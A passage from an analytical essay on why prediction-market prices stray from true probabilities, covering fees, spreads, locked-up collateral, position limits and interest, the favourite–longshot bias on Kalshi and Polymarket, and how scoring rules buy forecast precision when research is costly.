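The contrast with Iowa is large, but the 2016 figures are poor evidence about the effect of fees. On most of the days when PredictIt's prices were far off, a trader could have made a good profit even after paying the fee, so something else must have held traders back. Until October 2015, PredictIt made traders fund each contract separately and wait until the election to be paid. Stershic and Gujral estimate that the available profit fell by about 55 cents per set when PredictIt began to count linked contracts together and release the surplus funds.

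The 2020 markets fit the fee explanation much better. Prices for the Democratic nomination added up to more than $1.10 on three days out of four, but a trader could rarely have made ten cents after the fee. We would expect this if traders stopped correcting prices once the fee would have taken all their profit.

Even so, other differences between the exchanges could account for part of the gap. Prices moved in steps of one cent on PredictIt and a tenth of a cent on Iowa. PredictIt also offered contracts on 21 Republican candidates in 2016, while Iowa offered four and a contract on everyone else. Twenty hopeless candidates at the minimum price of one cent add twenty cents to the total. In Stershic and Gujral's regression, each extra candidate with a price above zero was associated with another 3.7 cents of arbitrage profit. PredictIt also banned automated trading and capped each trader's position.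 Stershic and Gujral say more research is needed to establish which feature caused what.

### Do fees push prices in one direction?

A band gives the maximum size of a price's error, but not its direction. In *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, Whelan (2023) models a market where the price would be exactly right if there were no fees. Traders disagree about the probability, but their beliefs are spread evenly around the truth, and wealthy traders are no better informed than poor ones. Their risk aversion makes each trader's stake proportional to her wealth and to the edge she thinks she has. Optimists buy Yes, pessimists buy No, and without fees the price settles at the average belief.

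A trading fee stops anyone whose belief differs from the price by less than the fee from trading. In this model, these are the people with the most accurate beliefs. The price still stays close to the truth because the remaining optimists and pessimists roughly cancel out. Whelan warns that the people at the two extremes may not balance as closely in a real market.

The cancelling is exact only for an event with an even chance. A fee raises the risk of backing a long shot by a larger proportion than the risk of backing a favourite. When the long shot costs 10 cents, a one-cent fee makes its variance 16 percent higher than the favourite's. Backers of long shots therefore buy less than equally confident backers of favourites, and the price falls until the two sides balance. With a flat one-cent fee, prices for the least likely events end up about 15 percent below the true probability. Kalshi's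 formula raises about the same revenue if events of every probability are equally common, but prices fall at most 3 percent below the true probability, or 0.06 of a cent for an event with a 2 percent chance.

In Whelan's calculations, equal trading fees on both sides push the price of a long shot below its true probability, though only slightly under Kalshi's formula. His abstract says that equal fees don't shift the price away from the true probability and that fees on winnings do, but a 7 percent charge on winnings lowers the long shot's price by a similar amount. For comparison, he invents a scheme that applies Kalshi's formula to winners only. It takes a smaller share of the profit on a long shot than on a favourite, so people buy more long shots and their prices end up slightly too high.

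Under all four schemes, buyers of long shots lose a larger share of their money than buyers of strong favourites. With the flat one-cent fee, buyers of the least likely events lose about 25 percent even though they buy at prices below the true probability, because the fee adds 50 to 100 percent to a price of one or two cents.

### Long shots on Kalshi

Gamblers on horses and sports tend to overpay for long shots and underpay for favourites, which economists call the favourite–longshot bias. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) looked for this bias on Kalshi, using every market from 2021 to April 2025 that stayed open for at least a day, attracted at least $1,000 of trading and ended with a reasonably narrow gap between bids and offers. For each of the 46,282 contracts in these markets, they recorded the last price and any price at the same time of day on each of the ten days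 before. Counting both the Yes and No sides of each trade, they had 313,972 prices to compare with outcomes.

Events with higher prices did happen more often, and prices became more accurate as contracts neared their end. But people who paid 10 cents or less for a contract lost over 60 percent of their money on average, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. A small error in the price of a long shot can cause a large percentage loss. For example, a 5-cent contract that wins 3 percent of the time loses its buyer 40 percent on average before fees.

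Kalshi's fee can't have directly caused much of this. The formula caps it at 7 percent of the price, and makers paid no fee during these years but still lost money on cheap contracts. Across contracts of all prices, makers lost an average of 9.6 percent and takers 31.5 percent. The fee accounts for at most seven percentage points of that difference. The rest comes from makers getting better prices and takers buying a disproportionate share of the cheapest contracts.

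Fees might still have protected the bias by making it too expensive to correct, but a rough calculation suggests that they protected only a small part of it. The straight line that Bürgi and colleagues fit to their Yes contracts implies that those priced at 5 cents won about 3.4 percent of the time, so they were overpriced by 1.6 cents. A trader who knew this could have bought No for 95 cents, paid a third of a cent in fees and expected a profit of about 1.2 cents. The fee would have protected roughly a fifth of the error, or none of it if she had posted an offer and waited for someone to accept.

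Fees would also bias prices in the wrong direction. In Whelan's model, Kalshi's fee formula makes long shots slightly too cheap, but on Kalshi they were too expensive. Earlier researchers found no such bias on the Iowa markets, where trading is free, but this doesn't show that fees cause the bias, because the two exchanges attract different people and list different questions. The bias on Kalshi also changed shape in 2025, although the taker's fee stayed the same. The line's slope was less than half what it had been in 2024, and the underpricing of favourites had nearly vanished, although by the same line a 5-cent Yes contract was still about 1.7 cents too expensive.

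To find out what could cause the losses they saw, Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which people with strong opinions accept existing offers and pay a fee (takers), while people with moderate opinions post their own offers (makers). If people's beliefs are right on average, makers in the model profit at every price and profit most on cheap contracts, which is the reverse of what happened. None of the versions with unbiased beliefs fit well. In the best-fitting versions, people's average belief lies 6 to 12 percent of the way from the true probability to 50 percent. With a shift of 9 percent, for example, people on average think an event with a 5 percent chance has about a 9 percent chance.

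This is good evidence that fees and honest disagreement are not enough to explain the prices. It is weaker evidence that mistakes about probabilities explain the rest, because the model assumes that everyone trades for expected profit. People who enjoy holding a long shot, as they might enjoy a lottery ticket, would also overpay for it without being wrong about its chances.

Either way, somebody could have made money by betting against them, and Bürgi and colleagues suggest three reasons why too few did. Most of the markets were small, with a median of about $9,000 staked on each contract. The bets were also risky. Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percent. Finally, perhaps nobody had noticed the bias. If that is the main reason, the bias should shrink now that the finding has been published.

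### What the fees pay for

Abolishing fees would not remove the band, because a taker also pays for the gap between the best bid and the best offer. Bürgi and colleagues reproduce Kalshi's order book for a contract on whether US prices would rise by more than 0.3 percent in April 2025. Six days before the announcement, Yes cost 32 cents and No cost 72. With a fee of about 1.5 cents, Yes was worth buying only for someone who put the chance above 33.5 percent, and No only for someone who put it below 26.6 percent. Anyone in between had no reason to buy either, and the gap between the makers' prices accounted for more of that range than the fees did. Only $33.60 worth of Yes was on offer at 32 cents, and the rest cost 33 cents or more.

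Makers leave a spread between their bids and offers because they risk trading with people who know more than they do. An exchange can pay them to narrow it. Kalshi opened a market maker program in March 2024 with the stated aim of adding liquidity and tightening spreads. Polymarket uses its taker fees for the same purpose. At its launch in January 2026, Polymarket's *Maker Rebates Program* covered only fifteen-minute markets on bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. It paid makers all of the fees for the first three days and 20 percent in the following week, divided according to how much of each maker's liquidity traders had used. On the separate US exchange, takers have paid 0.1 percent of the contracts' price and makers have received 0.1 percent, according to Polymarket US's *Trading Fee Schedule*.

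A taker gains from such a scheme only if makers improve their prices by more than the fee. In the inflation market, the gap between bid and offer would have to be at least three cents narrower than without fees, because a taker pays half the gap but the whole fee. If makers compete hard and receive everything that takers pay in fees, the better prices should roughly offset the fee, leaving traders paying about the same overall.

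The benefit of a fee is easier to calculate for an automated market maker, which can't withdraw its offers when news arrives. In Milionis and colleagues' model of cryptocurrency exchanges, traders stop at the edge of the band. They find that when blocks are frequent, a fee cuts arbitrageurs' profits, which are the liquidity providers' losses, by the fraction of time that the price spends inside the band. In the example with a 0.3 percent fee, arbitrageurs found a worthwhile trade in about 12 percent of blocks, so the providers lost about 12 percent of what they would have lost with no fee. Doubling the fee would double the width of the band and reduce their losses to between 6 and 7 percent of the no-fee amount, a much smaller reduction than the first 0.3 percent achieved.

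When providers lose less, they can supply more depth for the same money, and more depth reduces the errors that remain because correcting them has a fixed cost. The sponsor of a prediction market faces the same choice. Suppose a sponsor uses Hanson's market maker, which can lose at most b × ln 2 on a question that opens at 50 percent, and traders will buy 50,000 contracts. The sponsor charges a flat fee and uses all the revenue to cover the possible loss. When the price is near 50 percent, making a correction takes a trader $1 of effort.

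| Fee per contract | Revenue | Depth (b) it covers | Smallest error worth correcting | Error left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 cents | $125 | 180 | 5.5 points | 0.25 points |
| 1.25 cents | $625 | 902 | 3.6 points | 1.25 points |
| 2 cents | $1,000 | 1,443 | 3.9 points | 2 points |
| 5 cents | $2,500 | 3,607 | 6.2 points | 5 points |

The correction threshold is lowest with a fee of about 1.2 cents. A lower fee leaves the market too shallow to repay the trader's effort, while a higher fee raises the threshold more than the extra depth lowers it. A sponsor who cares more about how close the price comes after a correction would charge less. So would a sponsor with a busier market, because a small fee on many trades raises enough money. With a hundred times as many contracts, the best fee is about a quarter of a cent and the threshold falls to 0.8 points. All of this assumes that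 a higher fee doesn't reduce the number of contracts people buy. If it does, each cent of fee funds less depth than the table shows.

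## What do locked-up money and position limits add to the error?

Kalshi and Polymarket charge very low fees on contracts priced near zero, yet a contract on something impossible can trade at several cents for months. To bet against it, a trader has to put up almost a dollar per contract and wait for settlement. Exchanges can make this bet harder by capping how much each trader may hold, or by demanding more collateral than she could lose.

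### The cost of waiting

Suppose an event can't happen and its Yes contract trades at m. A No contract costs 1 − m and pays a dollar at settlement, so its buyer earns m/(1 − m) on her money. If she could earn R elsewhere over the same period, she buys only when m/(1 − m) is greater than R, which means

m > R/(1 + R)

If traders can earn 4 percent a year elsewhere, a contract with one year left can stay as high as 3.8 cents even though every trader knows it is worthless. This maximum falls to 1.9 cents with six months left and 0.3 cents with one month left, so the price may drift down all year without any news.

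If the event has probability p, buying Yes pays only when its price is below p/(1 + R), and buying No pays only when the price of Yes is above (p + R)/(1 + R). The table shows the resulting no-arbitrage bands in cents for traders who could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere, pay no fees and hold to settlement.

| Time to settlement | Right price 0 | Right price 1 | Right price 10 | Right price 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
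| 1 month | 0 to 0.3 | 1.0 to 1.3 | 10.0 to 10.3 | 49.8 to 50.2 |
| 6 months | 0 to 1.9 | 1.0 to 2.9 | 9.8 to 11.7 | 49.0 to 51.0 |
| 1 year | 0 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 4.8 | 9.6 to 13.5 | 48.1 to 51.9 |
| 2 years | 0 to 7.5 | 0.9 to 8.5 | 9.2 to 16.8 | 46.2 to 53.8 |

For a given waiting time, the band is equally wide at every price. At 50 cents it extends the same distance on both sides, but near zero almost all of it lies above the right price, and near a dollar almost all of it lies below. Prices at the extremes therefore tend to err towards 50 percent. These errors are also larger in proportion, so for a whole year an event with a 1 percent chance can look almost five times as likely as it is.

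The error is lopsided because the two sides put up different amounts. If a contract priced at 20 cents is worth 22, a buyer of Yes expects to earn 10 percent. If it is worth 18, a buyer of No pays 80 cents for something worth 82 and expects to earn only 2.5 percent, less than a savings account would pay over a year. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, traces this argument to a 2012 model by Antweiler.

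### Betting against the Second Coming

Polymarket's 2025 contract on the return of Jesus Christ is a convenient test because few traders can have disagreed about the probability. When Neyman discussed it in a March 2025 blog post, *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year*, Yes was trading at about 3 cents with some nine months to go. A buyer of No would therefore earn about 4 percent a year, close to the yield on Treasury bills. Neyman estimated that pushing the price of Yes down to 1 cent would take more than $1 million, and the last buyers of No would earn 1 percent by the end of the year.

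This explains why nobody corrected the price, but not why anyone paid 3 cents for Yes. The theory Neyman found most convincing came from a friend who traded on Polymarket. It holds that people bought Yes because they expected holders of No to need cash later. Someone who had paid 97 cents for No might sell at 95 cents in November to bet on the New York mayoral election, and a buyer of Yes could then sell at 5 cents.

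Something similar had happened in 2024. Contracts on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky traded at about 0.3 percent in late October and reached about 1.5 percent on election day, although Neyman put her real chance at 0.1 percent. He attributes the rise to traders selling their No contracts to raise money for other bets.

There are several rival explanations:

- Some people may have bought Yes as a joke. Readers of Neyman's post pointed out that several buyers had spent hundreds of dollars, which is expensive for a joke but not unheard of.
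- Some may have believed it. Neyman thought this unlikely among people who use prediction markets.
- Polymarket might have settled the contract wrongly. Holders of a separate cryptocurrency vote on disputed outcomes, and readers cited a contract on a Ukrainian minerals deal that paid out on Yes without a deal. Neyman expected Polymarket to overrule such a vote in this case.
- Polymarket pays traders for posting offers. One reader noted that when a price is below 10 cents, a trader must post orders on both sides to qualify, so she may bid for a contract she knows is worthless. Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* confirms that the program encourages balanced offers close to the current price.

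The 2026 version of the contract helps separate these explanations. Early in the year, it traded at around 2.5 cents, below the limit of about 3.5 cents implied by a 4 percent return. Polymarket then opened a second contract on whether the price of the first would be above 5 cents on 17 February. *When Derivatives Distort The Odds On Polymarket, Fake News Follows* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that traders bought Yes on the original to influence the second contract, and the price reached 4.7 cents. That was more than a cent above the limit, so for a few days anyone with spare cash could have beaten a savings account by betting against it. By 12 June, the price was 2.1 cents (CryptoSlate, *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?*), almost exactly the limit for the time remaining.

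The cost of waiting therefore seems to explain roughly how high the price can go before people with idle money bet against it. The price's position below that level, and its occasional jumps above it, depend on who wants to buy Yes. Side bets clearly mattered in February, and payments for posting offers may have mattered too. The Defiant's *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return* reports that one user accidentally put $70,000 of their own money into rewards for people posting offers on this contract.

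### How much of the error near certainty comes from waiting?

Gebele and Matthes looked for the same discount across Polymarket. They took contracts on which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for a week, excluded those that later reversed sharply, and used the highest prices at each length of time before settlement to estimate the discount traders required for waiting. Before any adjustment, each extra hundred days to settlement was associated with another 1.7 cents of underpricing. Their estimated discount accounted for 48 to 88 percent of this pattern.

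The range depends on the annual return attributed to waiting, which runs from about 3 percent to 7 percent. Some of the 7 percent is probably payment for risk. Excluding contracts that reversed also removed many of the cases in which a buyer of a 95-cent contract lost everything, so the remaining contracts look safer than they would have seemed at the time.

Earlier estimates from the exchange Intrade were larger. Maresca reports that Page and Clemen (2013) found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points at prices of 20 and 80 cents for contracts with more than 100 days to run. But the effect of waiting is hard to separate out in such data, because traders also know different things about distant events than about near ones.

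Maresca avoided this problem by running 400 simulated markets in which language models traded contracts with a true probability of 5 or 95 percent. The models received the same amount of information whether the contract settled in four days or two years, and they could invest their money elsewhere. The average error in the final price was 2.0 points in the four-day markets and 2.8 in the two-year markets. An extension of Antweiler's model had predicted an increase of about six points. However, language models tend to price assets more rationally than people do, so human traders might have done worse.

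### Collateral for bets that can't all lose

An exchange can release some of a trader's money before the market settles if some of her bets offset one another. Suppose three candidates are running and she holds No on A and No on B. At least one of those contracts must pay a dollar, and both will pay if C wins. Polymarket lets her swap the pair for a dollar now and a Yes contract on C, so she has to wait only for the uncertain second dollar.

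In a race with eight candidates, seven of whom are hopeless, this conversion spreads the discount on one contract over seven, so a No contract that would otherwise trade 3.8 cents below a dollar should trade only about half a cent below. Gebele and Matthes found that prices in markets with conversion were closer to a dollar over most time spans, and closest in markets with many outcomes.

Other exchanges have demanded far more collateral than a trader could lose. On the Iowa Electronic Markets, someone selling a contract at 99 cents needed a full dollar in her account, though she could lose at most one cent. Rothschild and Pennock (2012) explain in *The Extent of Price Misalignment in Prediction Markets* that a seller first had to buy a complete set of contracts for a dollar and then sell the one she didn't want.

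Traders prefer price gaps that return their money quickly. Gebele and colleagues estimate that traders made $1.086 million on Polymarket from arbitrage that used the conversion, but only $32,000 from assembling complete sets and holding them until settlement.

*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examined 588 million Polymarket trades up to March 2026 and found that losses on contracts under 10 cents were no smaller in events where traders could share collateral. This counts against a simple version of the theory that the cost of collateral keeps long shots overpriced, but it isn't decisive, because the estimate of the bias is uncertain and depends on how the trades are weighted. Buyers of these contracts lost 19 cents per dollar when the researchers pooled all purchases, with a margin of error that includes zero, but gained 4 cents per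 dollar when each event counted equally.

### An $850 limit

PredictIt used to let each trader risk no more than $850 on a contract. Suppose a candidate trades at 10 cents and a trader knows the right price is 5 cents. She can buy 944 No contracts at 90 cents each and expects to make $47 before fees. If finding the error took $50 worth of her time, it wasn't worth finding. If the right price were 15 cents, she could buy 8,500 Yes contracts and expect to make $425.

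With a cap of K dollars and a fixed cost of c, the smallest overpricing worth correcting at a price of q is c(1 − q)/K, and the smallest underpricing is cq/K. In this example, these are 5.3 and 0.6 cents. A cap on dollars, like the cost of waiting, therefore lets long shots stay overpriced by much more than they can stay underpriced.

A cap also means that many informed people are needed to correct a price that one wealthy trader could otherwise have corrected alone. Neyman recalls that PredictIt gave Donald Trump about a 16 percent chance of becoming president after he had lost the 2020 election. At that price, $850 of No contracts would have earned about $160 before fees. That 19 percent return was far more than anyone needed for waiting a few weeks, but the cap stopped anyone from investing more than $850.

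In the autumn of 2024, Harris's contract traded several cents higher on PredictIt than on Polymarket. To see how the rules could sustain such a gap, suppose the contract costs 48 cents on PredictIt and 40 cents on Polymarket. A trader can bet against Harris on PredictIt for 52 cents and for her on Polymarket for 40 cents, which before fees guarantees a profit of 8 cents on every dollar paid out. PredictIt's 10 percent fee on profits reduces this to about 5.4 cents, even if the trader adjusts the size of the two bets to allow for it. PredictIt's position limit then holds the total profit to about $84, on nearly $1,500 of locked-up money. If the trader has to withdraw the winnings from PredictIt and pay its 5 percent charge, the guaranteed profit falls to $37.

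Gaps were smaller between exchanges that allowed large bets. In October 2024, Kalshi's *Great deal. Bad graphic design* advertised election positions of up to $100 million without trading fees. From when Kalshi listed its election contracts that month until the vote, Trump's price averaged 2.4 points higher on Polymarket than on Kalshi, according to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026). Locking up money for a month costs only about 0.3 cents, so it can't explain most of that difference. Restricted access probably explains more, because Polymarket was closed to Americans at the time, and moving money onto it required cryptocurrency and could take days. One trader was also building a Trump position there, reportedly of more than $30 million.

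### If the error grows first

A trader who is right about the outcome can still lose money if she has to sell early. Someone who paid 99.7 cents for No on Harris winning Kentucky and needed the cash on election day would have sold at about 98.5 cents, even though Harris later lost the state.

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) argues that this risk is especially serious for professionals, because most of them invest other people's money. Imagine a fund manager who puts $1 million of her clients' money into an asset at $80, knowing that it will eventually be worth $100. The price first falls to $60, because the investors who mispriced the asset have become more pessimistic, and her fund is now worth $750,000. She knows that the expected return has risen from 25 percent to 67 percent, but her clients see only that she has lost a quarter of their money. If they withdraw half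 of what remains, she has to sell $375,000 of the asset at the low price, which pushes the price down further.

A manager who foresees this will invest less at $80 and keep some money in reserve. Errors therefore last longer, and professionals may do least to correct them when they are largest. The argument assumes that clients judge a manager by recent results because they can't evaluate her strategy. Someone investing her own money, with no debts and no other use for it, could wait.

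Prediction markets reduce this risk because traders usually pay their maximum possible loss upfront, so they don't face demands for more collateral if the gap widens. Contracts also have to settle at zero or a dollar, usually within months. By contrast, Rothschild and Pennock note, shares of one company listed on two exchanges can trade at different prices for years.

Even so, large gaps persisted in the markets Rothschild and Pennock studied. On the afternoon of 3 October 2012, a trader could buy a contract on Mitt Romney winning the presidency for 19.6 cents on Betfair and sell it for 29.8 cents on Intrade. Over the months before the election, they consistently found opportunities to make between 1 and 5 percent after estimated costs and risks. To check that the prices were real, they traded on eight days, investing $3,686 for an expected return of 6.4 percent over three months, after transaction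 costs. One $1,842 investment had no lasting effect on the gap. They often paid less than the best published offer, and new offers appeared after they had taken the old ones, so the order book understated how much a trader could earn.

Neither locked-up money nor fees explains these gaps very well. The difference between the exchanges tended to grow as the election approached, even though traders would have had to lock up their money for less time. Rothschild and Pennock estimated that a trader could make $15,000 to $20,000 over the last few months of the campaign. They suggest that this was too little to interest institutions, while higher fees, currency risk and the possibility that an exchange would fail deterred small investors. Probably few people had accounts on both exchanges.

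### Paying interest on open bets

Kalshi began paying interest on cash and open positions in October 2024, at 4.05 percent a year, and now pays 3.5 percent to eligible American customers with an average balance of at least $250. For a trader who could earn 4 percent elsewhere, the current rate lowers the price above which a worthless one-year contract is worth betting against from 3.8 cents to about 0.5. If everyone with money to invest expected 10 percent from shares, that price would fall only from 9.1 cents to 6.1.

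Polymarket pays 4 percent on selected contracts, with the stated aim of keeping long-term prices accurate. It has listed contracts on the 2028 presidential election, the 2026 midterms and the departure of several world leaders as eligible, but not the one on Jesus. Gebele and Matthes note that a trader can hold both Yes and No on an eligible contract and collect 4 percent with little risk, which may make her less willing to correct prices elsewhere on Polymarket. They had not yet seen clear evidence of this.

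Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket's Long-Term Problem*, a blog post by a trading-software company, describes a contract that pays no interest. The Seattle Seahawks' chance of winning the next Super Bowl was priced at 10.5 percent on Polymarket and 8.5 percent on Kalshi. If Kalshi's price was right, the expected return from betting against the team on Polymarket was about 2.2 percent over nine months. A savings account paying 4 percent a year would have earned more, so the error, if it was one, was too small to be worth correcting.

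In Maresca's simulation, paying interest removed about 83 percent of the extra error in two-year markets and raised the share of wealth that traders kept in contracts from 17 to 62 percent. Evidence from real markets is weaker. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts traded closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket, but the exchanges also differ in their fees, users and questions. On Polymarket, the discount for waiting shrank from late 2024, well before the exchange introduced its reward in September 2025. The contracts in Gebele and Matthes's sample then became much shorter, so the periods before and after the reward are hard to compare. Maresca noted in February 2026 that no contract lasting more than a year and a half had yet earned interest for its full term.

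There is no clear sign so far that paying interest has corrected prices near the extremes. The overpricing of 5-cent Yes contracts that Bürgi and colleagues found on Kalshi persisted into early 2025, after Kalshi began paying interest. On Polymarket, where the contract on Jesus's return earns no reward, betting against it paid about 4 percent a year in June 2026, about the same as in March 2025.

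## How precise a forecast does a scoring rule buy when thinking is costly?

Fees, position limits and locked-up money hold back people who already know the right answer. A forecaster who still has to find it has another reason to stop early, because each extra hour of research is just as much work as the last but usually teaches her less. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) uses the biased coin mentioned earlier to work out how precise she will choose to be.

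### Flipping a coin for information

The expert has to state the chance that the coin will land heads tomorrow, and she will be paid after that flip according to a proper scoring rule. At first she considers every bias from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. Today she can flip the coin at a cost of c per flip, deciding after each flip whether to continue. If she has seen k heads in n flips, she puts the chance of heads at (k + 1)/(n + 2). With no flips she says 50 percent, and after three heads in four flips she says 67 percent.

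The coin represents any question whose evidence comes in similar pieces. Neyman gives the example of predicting which of two advertisements a user will click, where an expert can pay people to choose between them. Weather forecasters run a simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions, and their estimate of the chance of rain is roughly the share of runs with rain. Each run takes about the same computing time, and a forecast generally combines five to 100 runs.

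A simpler version of the problem gives nearly the same answer. Suppose the expert settles on n flips in advance and reports the share that land heads. If the true bias is p, the squared error of her report averages p(1 − p)/n. Under the quadratic rule, she loses the stake B times her squared error, so imprecision and flipping together cost her

B × p(1 − p)/n + c × n

This total is smallest when

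n = √(B × p(1 − p)/c)

With a fair coin, a $100 stake and a cost of $1 a flip, she flips five times. A sixth flip would cost another dollar and save her only 83 cents. Her typical error, measured as a standard deviation, is then about 22 percentage points. In general it is

typical error = (p(1 − p) × c/B)^(1/4)

so it shrinks only with the fourth root of the stake.

| Stake | Flips at $1 each | Typical error for a fair coin |
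|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5 | 22 points |
| $1,600 | 20 | 11 points |
| $40,000 | 100 | 5 points |
| $25 million | 2,500 | 1 point |

The error shrinks with the fourth root of the stake because the number of flips grows with the square root of the stake, and the error shrinks with the square root of the number of flips. Halving the error therefore takes sixteen times the stake, compared with four times when the forecaster can learn the whole answer for a single fixed cost. A forecaster who could learn the coin's exact bias for $1 would do so on a $400 stake if she expected to be five points off. If she had to estimate the bias by flipping the coin, she would need a $40,000 stake to bring her expected error down to five points.

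This assumes that every flip is independent. Five weather simulations would leave a typical sampling error of 22 percentage points on an even chance of rain, and a hundred would leave five points. But all the runs share any flaw in the underlying model, so more runs won't remove it.

### Does the exact model agree?

By the main theorem about the coin, the expert's average error becomes proportional to the fourth root of c as the cost per flip, c, approaches zero. This matches the scaling in the table because only the ratio of cost to stake matters. Neyman also gives a formula for the number of flips under any sufficiently smooth rule, √(p(1 − p)G″/(2c)), where G″ is the curvature of the expected score. For the quadratic rule, G″ is 2B, which gives the simple formula exactly.

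The proof is difficult because the expert can decide after each flip whether to continue. Neyman begins with an expert who looks only one flip ahead and flips again whenever that flip would raise her expected score by more than c. He then shows that an expert who plans the whole sequence flips only slightly more often, and that the percentage difference approaches zero as c does.

When flips are expensive, the expert's starting belief noticeably affects how many times she flips. Treating all biases as equally likely saves her about three flips. In the $100 example she would flip twice, and if she got one head and one tail, a third flip would earn her exactly the $1 it cost. She would still be uncertain by about 22 points. On the $40,000 stake she would stop at about 97 flips instead of 100. Neyman's simulations of costly flips support the same ranking of scoring rules as the theorem.

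### What the sponsor pays

The sponsor can pay much less than the $40,000 stake by subtracting whatever the quadratic rule would give someone who always says 50 percent. Averaged over all possible coins, an expert who knew the exact bias would then earn a twelfth of the stake, or $3,333. An expert who has to flip the coin to learn about its bias earns about $3,250 before costs, and spends about $75 of that on flips.

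Most of that money pays for evidence she would have gathered for much less. Her first ten flips earn her five-sixths of what a perfectly informed expert would get, because they are enough to distinguish a heavily biased coin from a fair one. The stake has to be large only to make the last few flips, which improve the forecast very little, worth a dollar each. A sponsor who could watch her work would pay her for a hundred flips instead.

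An expert who reports a nearly 100 percent chance of heads also risks owing almost $30,000 if the coin lands tails. If the sponsor can't collect from her, he has to add a flat payment big enough to cover the worst case.

### The incentivization index

Since a scoring rule can be made more effective just by multiplying it, a fair comparison has to hold the budget fixed. Neyman and colleagues rank scoring rules by an incentivization index. In Neyman's account, they first scale each rule so that someone who says 50 percent without flipping earns zero and an expert who knows the exact bias earns 1 on average. The index is then the average, over all biases x from 0 to 1, of

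(x(1 − x)/G″(x))^(ℓ/4)

A lower index means a more precise forecast. The numerator is large near 50 percent, where individual flips are noisiest, and the denominator is the curvature at x. The more the sponsor dislikes large errors, the higher the ℓ he chooses. With ℓ = 1 he cares about the average error, with ℓ = 2 about the average squared error, and with a very large ℓ almost only about the worst errors.

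By the theorem, if a perfectly informed expert would earn M on average, the flipping expert's average error is about 0.95 × (c/M)^(1/4) × the index for ℓ = 1. This holds in the limit as c/M goes to zero, provided that G″ stays above some positive minimum and does not change too abruptly.

The sponsor would like high curvature everywhere, but curvature costs money because it raises what a well-informed expert earns. The best rule puts it where it reduces the error most for each dollar. For reports above one half, the score it pays for the outcome that occurs should rise with a slope proportional to

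(x^ℓ × (1 − x)^(2ℓ − 4))^(1/(ℓ + 4))

and the requirement that the rule be proper then determines the lower half. The next table compares two of these optimal rules with the standard ones when a perfectly informed expert would earn $1,000 on average and a flip costs $1. The last column gives the increase in budget that each rule would need to match the average error of the first.

| Scoring rule | Typical error, 50% coin | Typical error, 10% coin | Average error, all coins | Extra budget needed |
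|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for average error (ℓ = 1) | 8.0 points | 3.4 points | 4.3 points | none |
| Logarithmic | 7.0 points | 4.2 points | 4.4 points | 13% |
| Quadratic | 6.8 points | 5.2 points | 4.7 points | 49% |
| Best against the worst errors (ℓ very large) | 6.6 points | 6.6 points | 5.3 points | 130% |

The average errors in the fourth column are mean absolute errors, which are about a fifth smaller than standard deviations. They differ by only a point from top to bottom, but judging by the last column, the choice of rule still matters. Because of the fourth root, even a small improvement in precision is expensive to achieve by raising the stake, while changing the formula achieves it at no extra cost. Replacing the quadratic rule with the logarithmic one cuts the average error by about 7 percent, which would otherwise take roughly a third more money.

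The rules also differ in how much effort the expert spends on each coin. Under the logarithmic rule she flips every coin about 51 times, because the extra curvature near the extremes exactly offsets the lower noise there. Under the quadratic rule she flips a fair coin 55 times and a 10 percent coin only 33 times. The rule designed against the worst errors leaves her equally uncertain about every coin, so she has little reason to find out whether an event has a 98 or a 99 percent chance.

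No single rule is best for every ℓ. The logarithmic rule is close to the best at ℓ = 4, and the quadratic rule is close to the best at ℓ = 16. For ℓ = 1 or 2, a sponsor who doesn't want to compute the optimal rule can pay −√((1 − x)/x), where x is the probability the expert gave to the outcome that occurred. This formula comes from a proof about randomized algorithms and needs only about 4 percent more money than the best rule for average error.

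All these rankings treat every bias as equally likely. A sponsor who asks mainly about rare disasters would want a scoring rule with more of its curvature near zero than the rule that ranks best on the index, because coins with extreme biases make up only a small part of the index's average.

### Paying for one unit of effort

Sometimes a forecaster can choose only whether to read a report, not how much to learn. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* studies which rule gives her the strongest incentive to read it when payments must stay within fixed limits.

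Suppose the forecaster starts at 50 percent, reading a report will move her to 60 or 40 percent with equal probability, and her payment must lie between zero and $100. Under the quadratic rule, she expects $75 without reading and $76 with it, so she will spend up to a dollar's worth of effort on reading. If the sponsor instead lets her bet on Yes or No and pays $100 if she is right, she expects $50 without reading. After reading, she bets on the more likely side and expects $60, so the same report is worth $10 to her.

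| Reading moves her from 50% to | Gain under the quadratic rule | Gain from the single bet |
|---|---|---|
| 49% or 51% | $0.01 | $1 |
| 45% or 55% | $0.25 | $5 |
| 40% or 60% | $1 | $10 |
| 20% or 80% | $9 | $30 |
| 0% or 100% | $25 | $50 |

The bet is the best possible rule here. Her expected payment forms a V when plotted against her belief, with the same kind of kink as described earlier, located at her starting belief of 50 percent.

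The V is straight on both sides of its point, however, so the bet doesn't reward fine distinctions there. Someone who puts the probability at 60 percent bets on Yes, and so does someone who puts it at 90. Another document might move the first person to 55 or 65 percent, but she would bet on Yes in either case, so reading it is worth nothing to her. Under the quadratic rule, it would be worth 25 cents. This may not matter to a sponsor who only has to decide between two actions, with 50 percent as the dividing line, but the bet is the wrong rule for one who wants to know whether the risk is 60 or 90 percent. Bending the V slightly can make honest reporting strictly the best choice, but only by a small margin.

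The point of the V must also be at the forecaster's starting belief. Li and Libgober (2023), in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, give the payment terms for any starting belief. If she starts out 70 percent confident in Yes, the sponsor should pay $100 for a correct No and about $43 for a correct Yes, so that before she does any work she expects $30 from either bet. A report that would move her to 60 or 80 percent is then worth about $7 to her. If both payments were $100, the report would be worth nothing, since she would bet on Yes either way.

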